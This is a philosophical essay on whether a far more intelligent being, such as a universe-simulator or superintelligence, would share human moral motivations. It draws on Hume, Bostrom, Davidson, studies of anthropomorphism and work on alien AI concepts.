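# Would a Vastly More Intelligent Being Share Human Moral Motivations?

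## The argument from alien minds

According to the argument from alien minds, a being with a mind far more powerful than ours would reason so differently from us that we could neither predict its choices nor expect it to have our moral feelings. People who make this argument are usually thinking of either a superintelligence (a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in virtually every kind of thinking) or a simulator (a being or civilisation able to run a computer simulation of a universe with conscious inhabitants).

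A short version of the argument appears in the comments under "Evidence for simulation", a post on the discussion site LessWrong. One commenter proposed that whoever designed our universe must want what all intelligent life wants, which is to survive, to reproduce, and to have as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. The commenter concluded that the designer would run a single simulation if it were short of computing power, in which case ours would be the best compromise it could manage, or every world that added to its pleasure if it had power to spare, in which case ours would be one of a great many.

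A critic answered "Alien minds are alien", and added that the list of motives was too short even for intelligent life as we know it. If we wanted only pleasure, we would be eager for wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres. The first commenter took "alien" to mean incomprehensible, and replied that it is folly to discuss what nobody can imagine. But the critic had meant only "different", and a mind nothing like ours can still make sense to us.

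The critic then imagined a powerful being that offers to abolish death if you never have children and let it wipe your memory and permanently deceive you into thinking that people still die. The critic thought it would be perfectly sane to accept, even though the bargain does nothing for your own survival, reproduction or pleasure. (This isn't quite right, since you would no longer die either.) People care about what happens to others even when they will never find out, and the critic saw no reason to expect simulators to have simpler motives. Someone else in the thread asked why we should assume that the simulators evolved at all. If they didn't, they may not even want to survive and reproduce.

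"Alien" can describe a mind with unfamiliar goals, one with unfamiliar concepts, or one that we could never understand. These claims differ greatly in strength, and someone who starts from unfamiliar goals can easily end up asserting that we could never understand the mind.

David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779) contains much the same dispute about God. Demea, the most orthodox speaker, holds that gratitude, resentment, love, pity and envy suit the human situation and help keep us alive and active, so it is unreasonable to attribute them to a supreme being. Cleanthes, who infers a designer from the order of nature, replies rather as the LessWrong commenter did. He says that if our ideas of God do not correspond to God's real nature, nothing in the subject is "worth insisting on", and he asks how a mystic who calls God incomprehensible differs from an atheist who calls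 the first cause unknown. This is a fair reply to the claim that we can understand nothing about the being, but it does not answer the claim that the being is merely different from us.

### The steps of the argument

Nobody in the LessWrong thread laid the argument out in full. In numbered steps it goes like this:

1. A simulator's powers far exceed ours.
2. Powers so great make its reasoning unlike ours.
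3. We can predict a mind only by modelling it on our own.
4. So we cannot predict a simulator's choices.
5. Human moral motives come from contingent facts about us, that is, facts that could have been otherwise, such as how our ancestors lived and what they needed from one another.
6. So we have no ground to expect those motives in a simulator.

Premise 1 is close to true by definition. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) presumes that simulators would be superintelligent, because otherwise they could not have built the simulation. His own simulation argument gives some reason to take simulators seriously, but it does not depend on what they are like. He adds that they would be natural beings, subject to the laws of their own level of reality and quite possibly finite. They would not have to compute every atom, since a simulation needs only enough detail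 to seem real to the observers inside it, but even that is far beyond human ability.

Premise 2 is shakier, because a civilisation could be very powerful without its members reasoning differently from us. It might owe its computers to a very long history and leave the hard work to its machines, while its members go on thinking roughly as we do. "Unlike ours" may also mean only "better than ours". *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A being could have vastly more of that skill and still reason in a way we recognise, only faster and with fewer mistakes, but the argument works only if its reasoning differs from ours in kind.

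The online essay *An anthropomorphic AI dilemma* has the most careful account I know of how such a difference would lead to (4).

People interpret each other against a background of shared contexts, and much of the machinery behind human abilities is hidden from view. If another mind has little of that machinery, it is unclear to us what any given thought in it implies, so it is hard to say how its actions will affect the world. The essay's conclusion, that prediction would be hard, is weaker than (4). The philosopher Susan Schneider holds a similarly moderate view, according to the philosophy blog Conscious Entities. She expects many superintelligent aliens to be machines modelled on biological brains, and thinks we can draw some tentative conclusions about them even though they might ultimately be incomprehensible.

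As stated, (4) depends on the word "only" in premise 3. If we can predict a mind in another way, such as by working out what would serve its goals, then a simulator's strangeness does not by itself prevent us from predicting its choices.

Premise 5 restates Demea's point without the theology. Bostrom gives a modern version in his 2012 paper, arguing that human minds form a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds, where even the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, goes further in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, suggesting that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia.

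However, (6) does not follow from (5) alone, because a contingent fact about us could also be true of the simulator. Bostrom would not be surprised to find that an evolved alien had motives related to food, injury and offspring, or that an alien from a social species felt group loyalty and resented free-riders. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. So (6) requires the further premise that we have no reason to think the simulator's history resembles ours in the ways that matter. Bostrom sees no clear way to estimate how likely simulators are to resemble us, except perhaps by speculating about why they would create simulations. He also mentions that simulators might be the descendants of earlier humans, in which case (6) would be much harder to defend.

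### Two separate conclusions

Conclusion (4) is about what a simulator will do, and conclusion (6) is about what it wants. The distinction between final and instrumental goals helps to keep them apart. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to a final goal. Most people want money instrumentally and want their children to be well for its own sake. The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. For example, people tend to value their own survival for itself, whereas an artificial agent might value its survival only because surviving helps it achieve its final goal.

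A being can lack every human moral motive and still be fairly predictable. The online essay *Our Reality* imagines that an artificial superintelligence with an inhuman final goal runs our universe, and predicts its conduct in some detail. The superintelligence would simulate many biological civilisations to learn what kinds of superintelligence they tend to build. It would save computing power for its main goal by faking most of the cosmos and much of human history, and perhaps by leaving many apparent people without consciousness. The scenario is speculative but coherent, which is enough to show that an inhuman goal does not by itself make a being unpredictable. More generally, Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, but denies that this makes an agent's behaviour impossible to predict.

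Conversely, we can be confident of a being's motives without being able to predict its actions. Demea holds that God's attributes are perfect but incomprehensible, so he trusts in God's goodness without claiming to understand God's ways. Similarly, a patient may be sure that a surgeon wants the operation to succeed but have no idea where the surgeon will cut. If great intelligence brought moral insight and the motivation to act on it, a simulator might always do the right thing and still astonish us, because we were wrong about what was right. But someone who is sure of the surgeon's motives can at least predict that the surgeon will try not to kill the patient. Knowing a being's motives is useful only if (4) leaves room for such general expectations.

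Popular writing often blurs the line between how a mind thinks and what it cares about. An article in Mindplex, an online magazine, describes possible minds as varying "in unfathomable ways" in both respects, as though a difference in one implied a difference in the other. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson made a different jump at the end of a debate that Hippo Reads describes. He stressed how far a higher intelligence might stand above us, as we stand above chimpanzees, and then found it easy to imagine that such a being had created our lives for its entertainment. He was attributing a very human motive to a being far more intelligent than humans.

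### Knowing, caring and foretelling

Suppose a simulator can cancel an earthquake that is about to bury a simulated city. Would the simulator know that we consider it wrong to let this happen, and would it care? Could the people in the city predict what it would do?

A being that can read every diary, sermon and law code in its simulation would very probably know what humans consider right and wrong. It could forecast our verdicts, perhaps better than we can, but it might do so without sharing them, as an anthropologist can report a taboo without accepting it. A moral judgement is a belief or verdict about what is right or wrong, whether or not it motivates whoever holds it, so the simulator makes one only if it reaches a verdict of its own.

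Caring is a further step that requires moral motivation, a pull to act that comes from what one judges right or from concern for others for their own sake. People's moral judgements typically move them at least to some degree, even though they do not always act on them (*Moral Motivation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006). Philosophers disagree about why. On the externalist view, which Finlay (2012) summarises in *Metaethics*, a moral judgement moves an agent only if the agent also has some relevant desire. A simulator without that desire could sincerely conclude that it ought to save the city and feel no pull to do so. Other philosophers think that beliefs can sometimes motivate by themselves, which would make such a simulator harder to conceive.

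Whether the people in the city could predict the simulator's choice depends on their evidence, and they could predict it correctly but still be mistaken about the motive. If they knew that the simulator was halfway through a study of their economy, they might correctly expect a rescue. But the simulator would be saving them in order to finish the study, which would not show that it cared about them, so they should not count on another rescue after the study ends.

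### Ignorance cuts both ways

Conclusion (6) is that we have no reason to expect a simulator to have human moral motives. People who accept it often go on to expect something definite and bad. The essay *Theodicy and the simulation hypothesis* raises the possibility that our simulators are "somehow beyond good and evil" and adds in brackets that, in practical terms, this means evil. In a forum thread called *The Cosmological Axis of Evil*, one participant sees no way to know whether an AI would treat humans as special, just as an ant colony cannot comprehend what humans do. The reply goes from this uncertainty to the definite conclusion that the entity running our simulation, if there is one, has no interest whatsoever in the development of human society.

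Evidence E changes the odds between a kind simulator (K) and a cruel one (C) by the factor P(E | K) / P(E | C), the probability of E if the simulator is kind divided by its probability if the simulator is cruel. If we have no idea what either simulator would do, we have no basis for setting this factor above or below 1, so the odds don't change. Ignorance also doesn't determine the starting odds. If we spread belief evenly over "kind", "cruel" and "indifferent", each gets one third. Adding a fourth hypothesis, that the simulator is partly kind and partly cruel, reduces each share to a quarter, even though we have learned nothing about simulators.

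If premise 5 removes our reason to expect compassion, it also removes our reason to expect cruelty. Wanting others to suffer is as specific a motive as wanting them to flourish, and Demea's list of sentiments fitted to human life includes resentment and envy as well as gratitude and pity.

The case for indifference is stronger, because indifference requires no special motive. One could argue that few of the goals a mind might have include human welfare, so a powerful mind we know nothing else about probably doesn't care about us. The forum thread quotes Yudkowsky's well-known line that the AI neither hates nor loves you but can use your atoms for something else. This may be a good argument, but it depends on a claim about which goals powerful minds are likely to have, and anyone who can justify that claim already knows something about such minds.

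In Hume's *Dialogues*, the sceptic Philo argues for indifference. He lists four hypotheses about the first causes of the universe: they are perfectly good, perfectly malicious, both good and malicious, or neither. He finds the last by far the most probable. The mixture of good and ill in the world counts against pure goodness and pure malice, and the steadiness of natural laws counts against a struggle between the two. Philo grants that the world's ills might be compatible with God's goodness if someone had established that goodness on other grounds.

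The opposite presumption also needs support. Facal (2024), in *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, argues that simulators would probably be benevolent, and that a principle of charity should keep us from thinking them cruel without good reason. Facal also argues separately for their benevolence, on the grounds that a civilisation able to run such simulations would need a long history of cooperation. Without that argument, the presumption of charity is no better supported than the forum thread's pessimism. Facal answers objections about simulators who cannot intervene, who act alone and are malevolent, or who make us suffer for a greater good, but does not consider simulators with alien minds.

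## Projecting human feelings onto other minds

Premise 3 of the argument, that we can predict a mind only by modelling it on our own, exaggerates something true about how people predict each other. Suppose two travellers are stuck in the same traffic jam. One misses her plane by five minutes, and the other misses his by an hour. Nearly everyone expects the first traveller to be more upset. You can predict this by imagining how you would feel in each case, without a theory of regret.

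On one account, you use your own capacities for feeling and deciding to work out how you would respond if you had the traveller's situation, beliefs and wants, and then attribute the result to her. Philosophers of mind call this the simulation theory, which is unrelated to the idea of simulated universes. Its main rival holds that we apply general knowledge about minds, such as that thirsty people look for water. People probably do both. Projection means predicting another mind by assuming that it feels or reasons as we would in its place.

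Projection can go wrong in two ways. You may get the inputs wrong, for instance because you don't know that the traveller was hoping to stay at home. Or her mind may work differently from yours, in which case correct inputs won't help. Humans are mostly alike in this respect. We have brains built on the same plan, bodies that get hungry, tired and hurt, and childhoods in which we depended on adults.

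How much two minds must share for projection to work depends on what you are trying to predict. A few people have never been able to feel pain. If one of them leans on a hot stove, you will wrongly expect them to jerk their hand away, but you can still predict how they will feel after forgetting a friend's birthday. Similarly, a non-human mind could be very unlike ours overall but share the mechanism behind one reaction, and projection would work for that reaction.

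### Imagined animals and unlimited gods

Psychologists have found that people struggle to stop projecting when they think about something very unlike themselves, which is where projection does most of its harm. In 1994 Thomas Ward asked people to imagine and draw animals from other planets, and most of the drawings had features typical of animals on Earth. Eyes, legs and matching left and right sides persist even when people try to be as imaginative as they can. Ward and Patterson (2002), in *The role of graded category structure in imaginative thought*, note that fiction authors and design engineers also rely on what they already know. College students also gave an extraterrestrial a more human form when the instructions described it as intelligent or emotionally complex than when they gave it a trait less central to our idea of a human.

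Part of this may come from the task. *The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* raises the objection that such experiments cue people with familiar categories, and someone who hears the word "animal" will naturally start from the animals they know. Eyes and legs may also be good guesses, since animals on any planet with light and solid ground could benefit from seeing and walking.

In *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, Barrett and Keil (1996) studied how people think about God, a being they explicitly accept is different from us. On a questionnaire, 17 of 18 university students agreed that God, if God exists, knows everything and can do several mental activities at once. The students also listened to eight short stories about God and, after each one, said which pieces of information it had included. In one story, a drowning boy prays while God is answering another prayer in another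 part of the world, and God soon moves a rock to free him. The story never says that God finished answering the first prayer before helping the boy, but many students remembered that it did. Students were right on only 39% of questions like this, which tested whether they attributed human limits to God, compared with 86% of questions about plain facts in the stories.

Memory was not the main problem. In a second study, Barrett and Keil let about 80 students keep the printed stories in front of them and take as long as they liked. The table shows accuracy on questions about the main character's limits as a percentage of accuracy on questions about plain facts.

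| Main character | Relative accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Superman | 46% |
| God, with instructions to think of God as radically different from a human | 56% |
| God | 62% |
| God, after a survey about God's powers | 77% |
| Three invented beings with God-like powers | 92% |

The first three results do not differ significantly, so the instruction to think of God as radically different from a human had no detectable effect. Readers did far better with the invented beings, whose powers they could look up in a written description. In a third study, 13 new students retold four of the stories in their own words, and 12 of them added human limits to God at least once. One wrote that a jet was so loud that God couldn't hear the birds.

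Westh (2011), in *Anthropomorphism in god concepts*, blames the wording of the stories. The one about the boy begins its key sentence with "Though God was answering another prayer", and "though" makes sense only if a distant prayer might have delayed God. On this view, the students correctly picked up what the sentence implied. Westh adds that the invented beings fit this explanation too, because their written descriptions steered readers away from a humanlike interpretation. The objection is strong, and Barrett and Keil's experiments don't fully answer it. But even if Westh is right, people reasoning about simulators could be misled in the same way, because they usually rely on stories too. A story in which a simulator "watches" a city and "decides" whether to save it may already lead the reader to picture someone who can watch and think about only one thing at a time.

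### From intelligence to goodness

The students in these experiments attributed human limits of attention and perception to God. The questions did not test whether they also attributed human kindness to God, and people may think a being is good without picturing it as human. *Good Gods Almighty* (2019) statistically analyzed superhuman beings from 20 countries on five continents and found that gods were more likely to count as morally good if they had few human features or resembled the God of classical theism. Demea's God, in Hume's *Dialogues*, is also considered good despite having few human features.

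People make a similar inference about machines. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine studies with 3,895 participants, most of them British. In one study, 362 people read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. The character had very low intelligence at first, then became vastly more intelligent after a breakthrough. Participants rated the character before and after the change. Myers and Everett told them to take "intelligence" to mean only the ability to achieve whatever goals one has, so nothing in the definition suggested that the goals would improve.

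People rated the character's moral competence and moral motivation separately. Competence covered knowing our moral norms, foreseeing good and bad outcomes, and being able to justify an action. Motivation covered wanting to avoid harm, to help others and to be fair. Both ratings rose after the breakthrough. The rise in competence was larger and is easy to defend, because a better thinker should be better at learning what humans consider wrong. But people also expected the character to be more morally motivated, by about one standard deviation for the AI (d = 1.07) and about half that for Tom (d = 0.56).

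In another study, Myers and Everett asked 365 people directly how the breakthrough would change the character. Participants expected moral motivation to increase by similar amounts in Tom and the AI. They also expected both to become more trustworthy and more dangerous, so they did not think greater intelligence would be an improvement in every respect.

It is less clear that projection explains these results. People might believe that intelligence and morality go together in humans and extend the pattern to machines, but that would not easily explain why the effect was sometimes stronger for the AI. Participants might instead have assumed that responsible developers would make sure the AI was moral. Myers and Everett think this unlikely, because the change in the story came only from a breakthrough in intelligence, and because participants made the same inference about Tom. They also mention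 earlier research in which people associated superhuman intelligence from brain enhancement with immorality, which suggests that the inference depends on how the intelligence came about. All of this evidence concerns people's opinions about imaginary characters. It helps explain why a benevolent superintelligence seems natural to many people, but it is not evidence that a superintelligence would be benevolent.

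### Anthropomorphic optimism

In *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes an error that combines projection with wishful thinking. You use your own brain to predict something that works quite differently, and expect it to reach a solution you would approve of.

The main example comes from biology, where some researchers before 1966 believed that predators would restrain their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. They relied on group selection, in which a trait spreads because it helps whole groups, even if it harms the individuals that have it. The biologist Michael Wade later created group selection in the laboratory by repeatedly selecting insect populations that contained few adults. The adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae.

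Yudkowsky's explanation is that a human brain looking for a solution proposes options that already rank fairly high by human preferences, so most horrible options never come to mind. A person who wonders how a group could keep its numbers down will think of having fewer children long before thinking of eating the girls. Natural selection has no such filter. Selection for few adults can favour either restraint in breeding or cannibalism, because both reduce the number of adults.

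Yudkowsky also suggests that we are too good at persuading ourselves. People often need to convince others that a plan serves everyone's goals, and they argue better for what they honestly believe, so we evolved to believe that our plans serve other people's goals. The biologists then made the same kind of case about natural selection, even though it can't be persuaded. This evolutionary explanation is more doubtful. A commenter pointed out that, in research on deception, most people detect lies at about chance, which would leave honest believers with little advantage over good liars.

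Another commenter thought Yudkowsky was too optimistic about humans, since societies short of resources have often enslaved their neighbours and prevented them from raising children. Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed only that cannibalism wouldn't occur to the reader, and that it hadn't occurred to the biologists. That is a reasonable defence of the example, but it means the filter differs between people, so someone from a rich and peaceful country can make the same mistake about other humans.

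Group selection can also have results that the early biologists would have liked. *Prosocial World's Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* describes how the animal breeder William Muir tried to raise egg production in caged hens. When Muir bred from the best layer in each cage, production fell, because the best layers were bullies that suppressed the other hens. After six generations the hens were attacking and killing each other. When Muir bred from all the hens in the most productive cages, the birds became peaceful, and production rose by 160% in six generations. How much group selection matters in nature is a separate dispute. In *The False Allure of Group Selection*, Pinker (2012) rejects newer theories that give it a large role.

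Someone who expected the animals in these experiments to behave decently would have been right about Muir's caged hens and wrong about Wade's insects. They would have predicted better by asking what could change the number the experimenter was selecting for. Peaceful hens lay more eggs per cage, and insects that eat the young leave fewer adults. We could make the same mistake about a simulator. If we somehow learned that it wanted less suffering in its simulation, we would probably expect cures and better harvests, but it could also reduce suffering by deleting the inhabitants.

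### Anthropodenial

The opposite mistake is to reject an explanation merely because it is human-like. The primatologist Frans de Waal called this "anthropodenial", meaning blindness to the human-like traits of other animals or the animal-like traits of humans.

De Waal argues that when an animal is closely related to us, a human-like explanation of its behaviour may be the simpler one. Many scientists have thought it safest to explain an animal's behaviour by the simplest mental process that could produce it. If a chimpanzee puts an arm around another that has just lost a fight, a cautious observer might look for a less human explanation than consolation. But humans console each other in much the same way, and the two species had a common ancestor only several million years ago. If humans and chimpanzees do this for quite different reasons, evolution must have produced two mechanisms where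 one would have been enough.

This argument weakens as the relationship becomes more distant. Some ants carry injured nestmates home in response to chemical signals. The behaviour resembles a human rescue, but ants and humans are so distantly related that we can infer little from the resemblance about what the ant feels, if it feels anything. We might have no common ancestor with a simulator. But if our simulators were descended from humans, dismissing every guess about their feelings as anthropomorphic would be the mistake de Waal described.

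### The shared-cause test

Both mistakes come from judging by overall resemblance. A better test for whether projection is sound is to ask what causes the trait in humans, and whether that cause is present in the other mind. Call the trait T and its cause C. The probability that the other mind has the trait is then

P(T) = P(T | C) × P(C) + P(T | not C) × P(not C)

Here P(T | C) is the chance of finding the trait when the cause is present, and P(T | not C) is the chance when it is absent. Suppose the cause produces the trait 90% of the time, the trait appears 10% of the time without it, and we think the other mind has a 30% chance of having the cause. Then P(T) is 0.27 + 0.07, or 34%. Careless projection means setting P(C) to 1, which would give 90%. Anthropodenial means setting P(C) near 0 without checking the evidence. The second term matters too, because different causes can produce the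 same trait, as when birds and bats evolved wings separately. Finding that a mind lacks the cause found in humans removes one reason to expect the trait but doesn't show that the trait is missing.

The numbers here are invented, and for most interesting traits nobody knows the real ones, but we can still use the test in easy cases. Dogs have pain nerves much like ours, inherited from the same ancestors, so we can safely expect a dog to dislike a burn. A laptop that shuts down when it overheats has no such nerves or ancestry, so we don't have the same reason to expect it to dislike heat. An AI system trained on human writing is a harder case, because the writing might pass on some human traits without the biology that first produced them.

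The likely causes of compassion include caring for helpless young and living in groups whose members need each other. The test goes wrong if we describe these causes too loosely. Ants also live in groups, so "social life" alone can't explain human compassion. Compassion can also be limited to a being's own group. Wolves cooperate within a pack and kill wolves from other packs, so a simulator that evolved in groups might be devoted to its own kind and indifferent to anyone it simulates.

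Human compassion extends further than that, to pets and even to characters in films, partly because faces and cries of distress trigger it wherever they come from. If a simulator's compassion worked the same way, the people in the threatened city would have some hope of rescue if the simulator saw their faces, but it might see only a table of casualties.

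## Whether a mind could be beyond human understanding

The shared-cause test works only if we can find out something about the other mind, such as whether its ancestors cared for helpless young. Some people who call a superior mind alien would deny that we can. They would need a separate argument for their view that its thoughts might be so far beyond our understanding that comparing it with a human would be pointless.

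### Grades of alienness

Suppose the simulator running the threatened city wants its simulated rivers to have as many bends as possible, and lets the earthquake happen because the rubble will divert a river. This goal is alien, since probably no human has ever had it, but anyone can state it in one sentence and see what it means for towns on riverbanks.

Suppose instead that the simulator protects certain earthquakes, certain marriages and certain games of chess, and ignores the rest. It treats the ones it protects as examples of a single kind of thing, for which we have no word. This simulator has alien concepts. We can't say what it is looking for, but we can see that it sorts things and acts on the result.

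An unintelligible simulator's activity might be as intricate as the life of a city, but no beliefs and wants that we could attribute to it would fit what it did. People also call a mind unintelligible when only some of its thoughts are beyond them, as quantum field theory is beyond most of us. It is fairly easy to argue that a mind could be partly unintelligible in this way, but much harder to argue that one could be wholly unintelligible.

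### The space of possible minds

The British philosopher Aaron Sloman calls the full range of minds that could exist "the space of possible minds". The cognitive roboticist Murray Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, explains that it includes the minds that evolved on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of artificial intelligence someone might build.

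Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, plots entities on two axes, human-likeness and capacity for consciousness. A brick is in the bottom corner, with almost none of either. The region for entities with a high capacity for consciousness but hardly any likeness to humans is empty, and Shanahan calls it the "void of inscrutability".

To see why Shanahan leaves it empty, imagine an entity whose behaviour seems as complex as that of a whole human society, but which nobody can understand or find a way to interact with. Shanahan thinks it would be a mistake to say that this entity may or may not be conscious and that we will never know which. He follows Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that words for experiences get their meaning from what people can observe together, not from something private. We learned to use the word "conscious" among creatures whose purposes we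 could see in what they approached and avoided. The word doesn't apply where we can discern no purposes, so Shanahan puts the entity next to the brick, even though it is far more complex.

*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) also describes how an entity might turn out to be less inscrutable than it looked. In its example, people find a featureless white cube on the Moon that has a distinctive pattern of heat. Scientists work out that the heat comes from computation, which consists of a simulated world and an agent that controls one object in it. Engineers then add their own object to the simulated world and use it to meet the agent, which Shanahan calls engineering an encounter. The encounter doesn't prove that the agent is conscious, but it lets people study the agent much as a diver studies an octopus.

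The cube looked no more like a mind than a brick does until someone decoded it. So our failure to make sense of an entity shows only that nobody has understood it yet. People in a simulated universe would have a harder task because they would be inside the cube and could meet the simulator only if it put something of its own into their world.

Even so, we can't conclude much about simulators from Shanahan's void of inscrutability. He describes the purpose of his diagram as purely rhetorical, and he is asking when we can call something conscious. To predict a simulator, we need to know what it believes and wants, whether or not it is conscious.

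### Davidson on charity

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we could never have grounds for attributing beliefs and wants to a wholly unintelligible being. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) gives an example involving two similar kinds of sailing boat, the ketch and the yawl. A ketch sails past, and your friend calls it a handsome yawl. Your friend may have mistaken one boat for the other, but if the view is clear and your friend's eyesight is good, your friend more likely uses the word "yawl" for what you call a ketch. You work out what the word means by assuming that your friend can see what is there.

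With a complete stranger the puzzle extends to every word at once. Davidson's argument then goes roughly like this:

1. To know what a speaker means we must know a good deal about what the speaker believes, and to know what the speaker believes in any detail we must know what the speaker means.
2. With a stranger we know neither. At most we can observe which sentences the stranger accepts, and when.
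3. We can make a start only by assuming that the stranger is largely right, judged by our own beliefs. If the stranger accepts a certain sentence when it rains and at no other time, we take the sentence to mean that it is raining.
4. We must also assume that the stranger is largely rational. Sentences bear on each other logically, so we have to find something that works like "not" and "and", and a speaker who mostly avoids contradiction.
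5. If no translation makes the stranger largely right and largely rational, we cannot say what the stranger believes or wants.
6. Then we have no ground for saying that the stranger believes or wants anything, and so no ground for calling it a mind.

Step 4 is clearer in a later defence of Davidson, Mantykoski (2006), *Untranslatable Languages*, than in Davidson's own paper. Davidson mainly discusses languages, but he doesn't think a speaker could lose language and keep the power of thought, so he would extend the argument to minds. He calls the policy of assuming that others are mostly right "charity", though he thinks we have no other way to begin interpreting them. The policy leaves room for plenty of mistakes and disagreements, provided we agree about enough else to notice them.

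Couldn't a language be mostly true even though nobody could translate it into ours? Davidson replies that we don't understand what truth in a language amounts to apart from translation. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield a statement of this form for every sentence:

"s" is true if and only if p

Here s is the foreign sentence and p is its translation into our language. If we can't translate s, we have nothing to put in place of p, so we can't say what would make the sentence true.

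Davidson also considers a chain of translators in which we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but Plutonian is too strange for us to translate. He asks how we would know that the Saturnian was translating anything. If the Saturnian told us so, we would start to wonder whether we had understood Saturnian correctly. This reply seems weak to me, because after years of successful trade and conversation with Saturnians, we would have good reason to take their word for it.

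More importantly, step 6 concerns what we have grounds to say, so it doesn't show that no such mind exists unless we assume that any mind must be recognisable to us. But it is still a problem for anyone who thinks a simulator would be wholly unintelligible. Calling something a simulator already implies that it knows how to build a vast computer and can run a universe on it when it wants to. Someone who then says that its mind makes no sense to us at all has taken back that description. They could say instead that our universe has an unknown cause that may not think, but then they have no reason to believe that this cause makes choices, predictable or otherwise.

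Cleanthes presses Demea in much the same way in Part IV of Hume's *Dialogues*. Demea has said that human thought is fleeting and successive, whereas God never changes and sees past, present and future in a single act. Demea admits that it would be an abuse of terms to call this thought or reason, but says that if piety makes us keep the words, we should accept that their meaning is incomprehensible. Cleanthes answers that a being without distinct and successive acts has no thought, will or love, and "is no mind at all". Philo remarks that by this standard nearly all orthodox theologians are atheists.

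Cleanthes allows that God has powers we can't comprehend, and objects only to attributes that rule out intelligence. But he assumes that a mind must think one thought after another, as ours does, and he admits he knows of no mind unlike the human. Davidson's version is better because it leaves open how a mind works inside. We could still understand a simulator that did all its thinking at once if what it said and did made sense.

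### Minds that are partly beyond us

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel imagines people who never advance beyond the mental age of nine. We can understand things that they never will. Beings who surpassed us by as much might likewise understand things that we never could. We can't say what those things are, but we can refer to them in general terms as truths we are unable to grasp.

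Edward (2009) objects in *Nagel on Conceivability* that Nagel explains only why it is natural to think some things are beyond human understanding, without answering the arguments that philosophers such as Davidson give against the idea. Edward offers an example that avoids those arguments. A child who knows how to play chess sees a player resign and asks why. The players show on the board that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, but the child can't follow, and tests show that the child will only ever understand simpler cases. The child can't understand the explanation despite having every concept in it, such as "king" and "move". So a language can express something that some of its speakers will never grasp. Even if Davidson is right that we could translate any language, Nagel's idea could still be true.

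The philosopher Timothy Williamson makes a similar case with Martians who are as far above us in intelligence as we are above cats. They speak fluent English and tell us that only their simpler expressions have English equivalents. Mantykoski replies on Davidson's behalf that intelligence comes in degrees but rationality doesn't, and that because we and the Martians are both rational, they could add their words to English. Many English speakers could never learn what mathematicians mean by a "Hausdorff space", but the phrase is still English. If the Martians communicate in a way that we couldn't learn even in principle, Mantykoski would not call it a language, and says we have no idea what it would be.

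This reply may save Davidson's thesis, but it makes the thesis almost useless for dealing with Martians, because Mantykoski accepts that much of the enlarged English would be as opaque to us as Martian was.

Other philosophers defend the possibility of "logical aliens", beings whose words and actions are unintelligible to us. *On being "Other-minded"* (2003) criticises the attempt to rule them out in advance on Davidson's grounds, and argues that understanding grows out of action and social life. This is a reason to doubt that Davidson has proved his case. But the article also rejects any limit set in advance on what we can come to understand, so it doesn't support the claim that we could never understand a simulator's mind.

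### A category without a name

*AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever 2024) gives two reasons why Davidson's method could fail to translate an AI system's output. The system might clearly act on beliefs and desires, for instance by sorting objects, but use distinctions that match none of ours. Or it might have no beliefs or desires, which the method needs in order to work. Cappelen and Dever consider the second problem more important and think we should probably expect it with familiar AI systems. Their main example is GPT-3, a text generator from 2020.

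Neither reason shows that a reasoner could be completely beyond our understanding. Davidson accepts that translation can fail in places, as long as we understand enough of the rest to see where it fails. A system with no beliefs or desires might still produce meaningful output, but it wouldn't be much like a simulator deciding whether to stop an earthquake.

Cappelen and Dever give an example of a local failure of understanding. People in a community are dying younger than they used to, and nobody knows why. Researchers give a data-mining system the community's medical records, weather data, crime reports, social media posts and traffic records. The system identifies one factor as crucial and finds it in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be a known disease, or a new disease that needs only a name. But it might also cut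 across all our categories, so that we wouldn't know what sort of thing to look for.

We do know something about this factor, because the system was sorting things by whether they had it. We might learn the category from examples, as children learn colours, but even a complete list might not be enough. If every animal with a heart also has kidneys, a list of those animals wouldn't tell a stranger which organ you had in mind. Cappelen and Dever also imagine a harder case, in which an AI redesigns its own system of maps until nobody can recognise them as maps, so we wouldn't even know that the system was sorting things.

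They propose two remedies, bridging and integration. Bridging means finding something in our own thought that corresponds to the alien content without matching it exactly. For example, a description of a painting leaves out a great deal but conveys part of what the painting shows. The two contents can also differ in kind. "Ouch" expresses pain, whereas "I am in pain" reports it, but someone who treated every "ouch" as a report would still communicate well enough.

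Integration means acquiring the alien concept ourselves. We could introduce a word, "gloobish", and define it as "having whatever feature makes the system's red light flash". Cappelen and Dever point out that this is too easy, since someone who knows no Greek could equally define "iliadic" as whatever the opening of the *Iliad* means. They want "gloobish" to mean the feature itself, as it does for the system. For that, we would need to stand in the right relation to the system, which depends on how its outputs get their meaning. If they get it from causal contact with other users, we might only need to interact with the system for long enough. If they get it from conventions of trust and truthfulness, integration might be impossible, because the system may be unable to take part in them.

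Suppose a simulator protects all gloobish cities and no others. The easy definition doesn't help a city's inhabitants decide whether to leave. A bridge would be more useful. If people noticed that most of the cities the simulator had protected were old ports, those living in an old port would have some reason to stay, although the pattern might fail in a new case. If they had fully acquired the concept of gloobishness, they could expect to get new cases right too.

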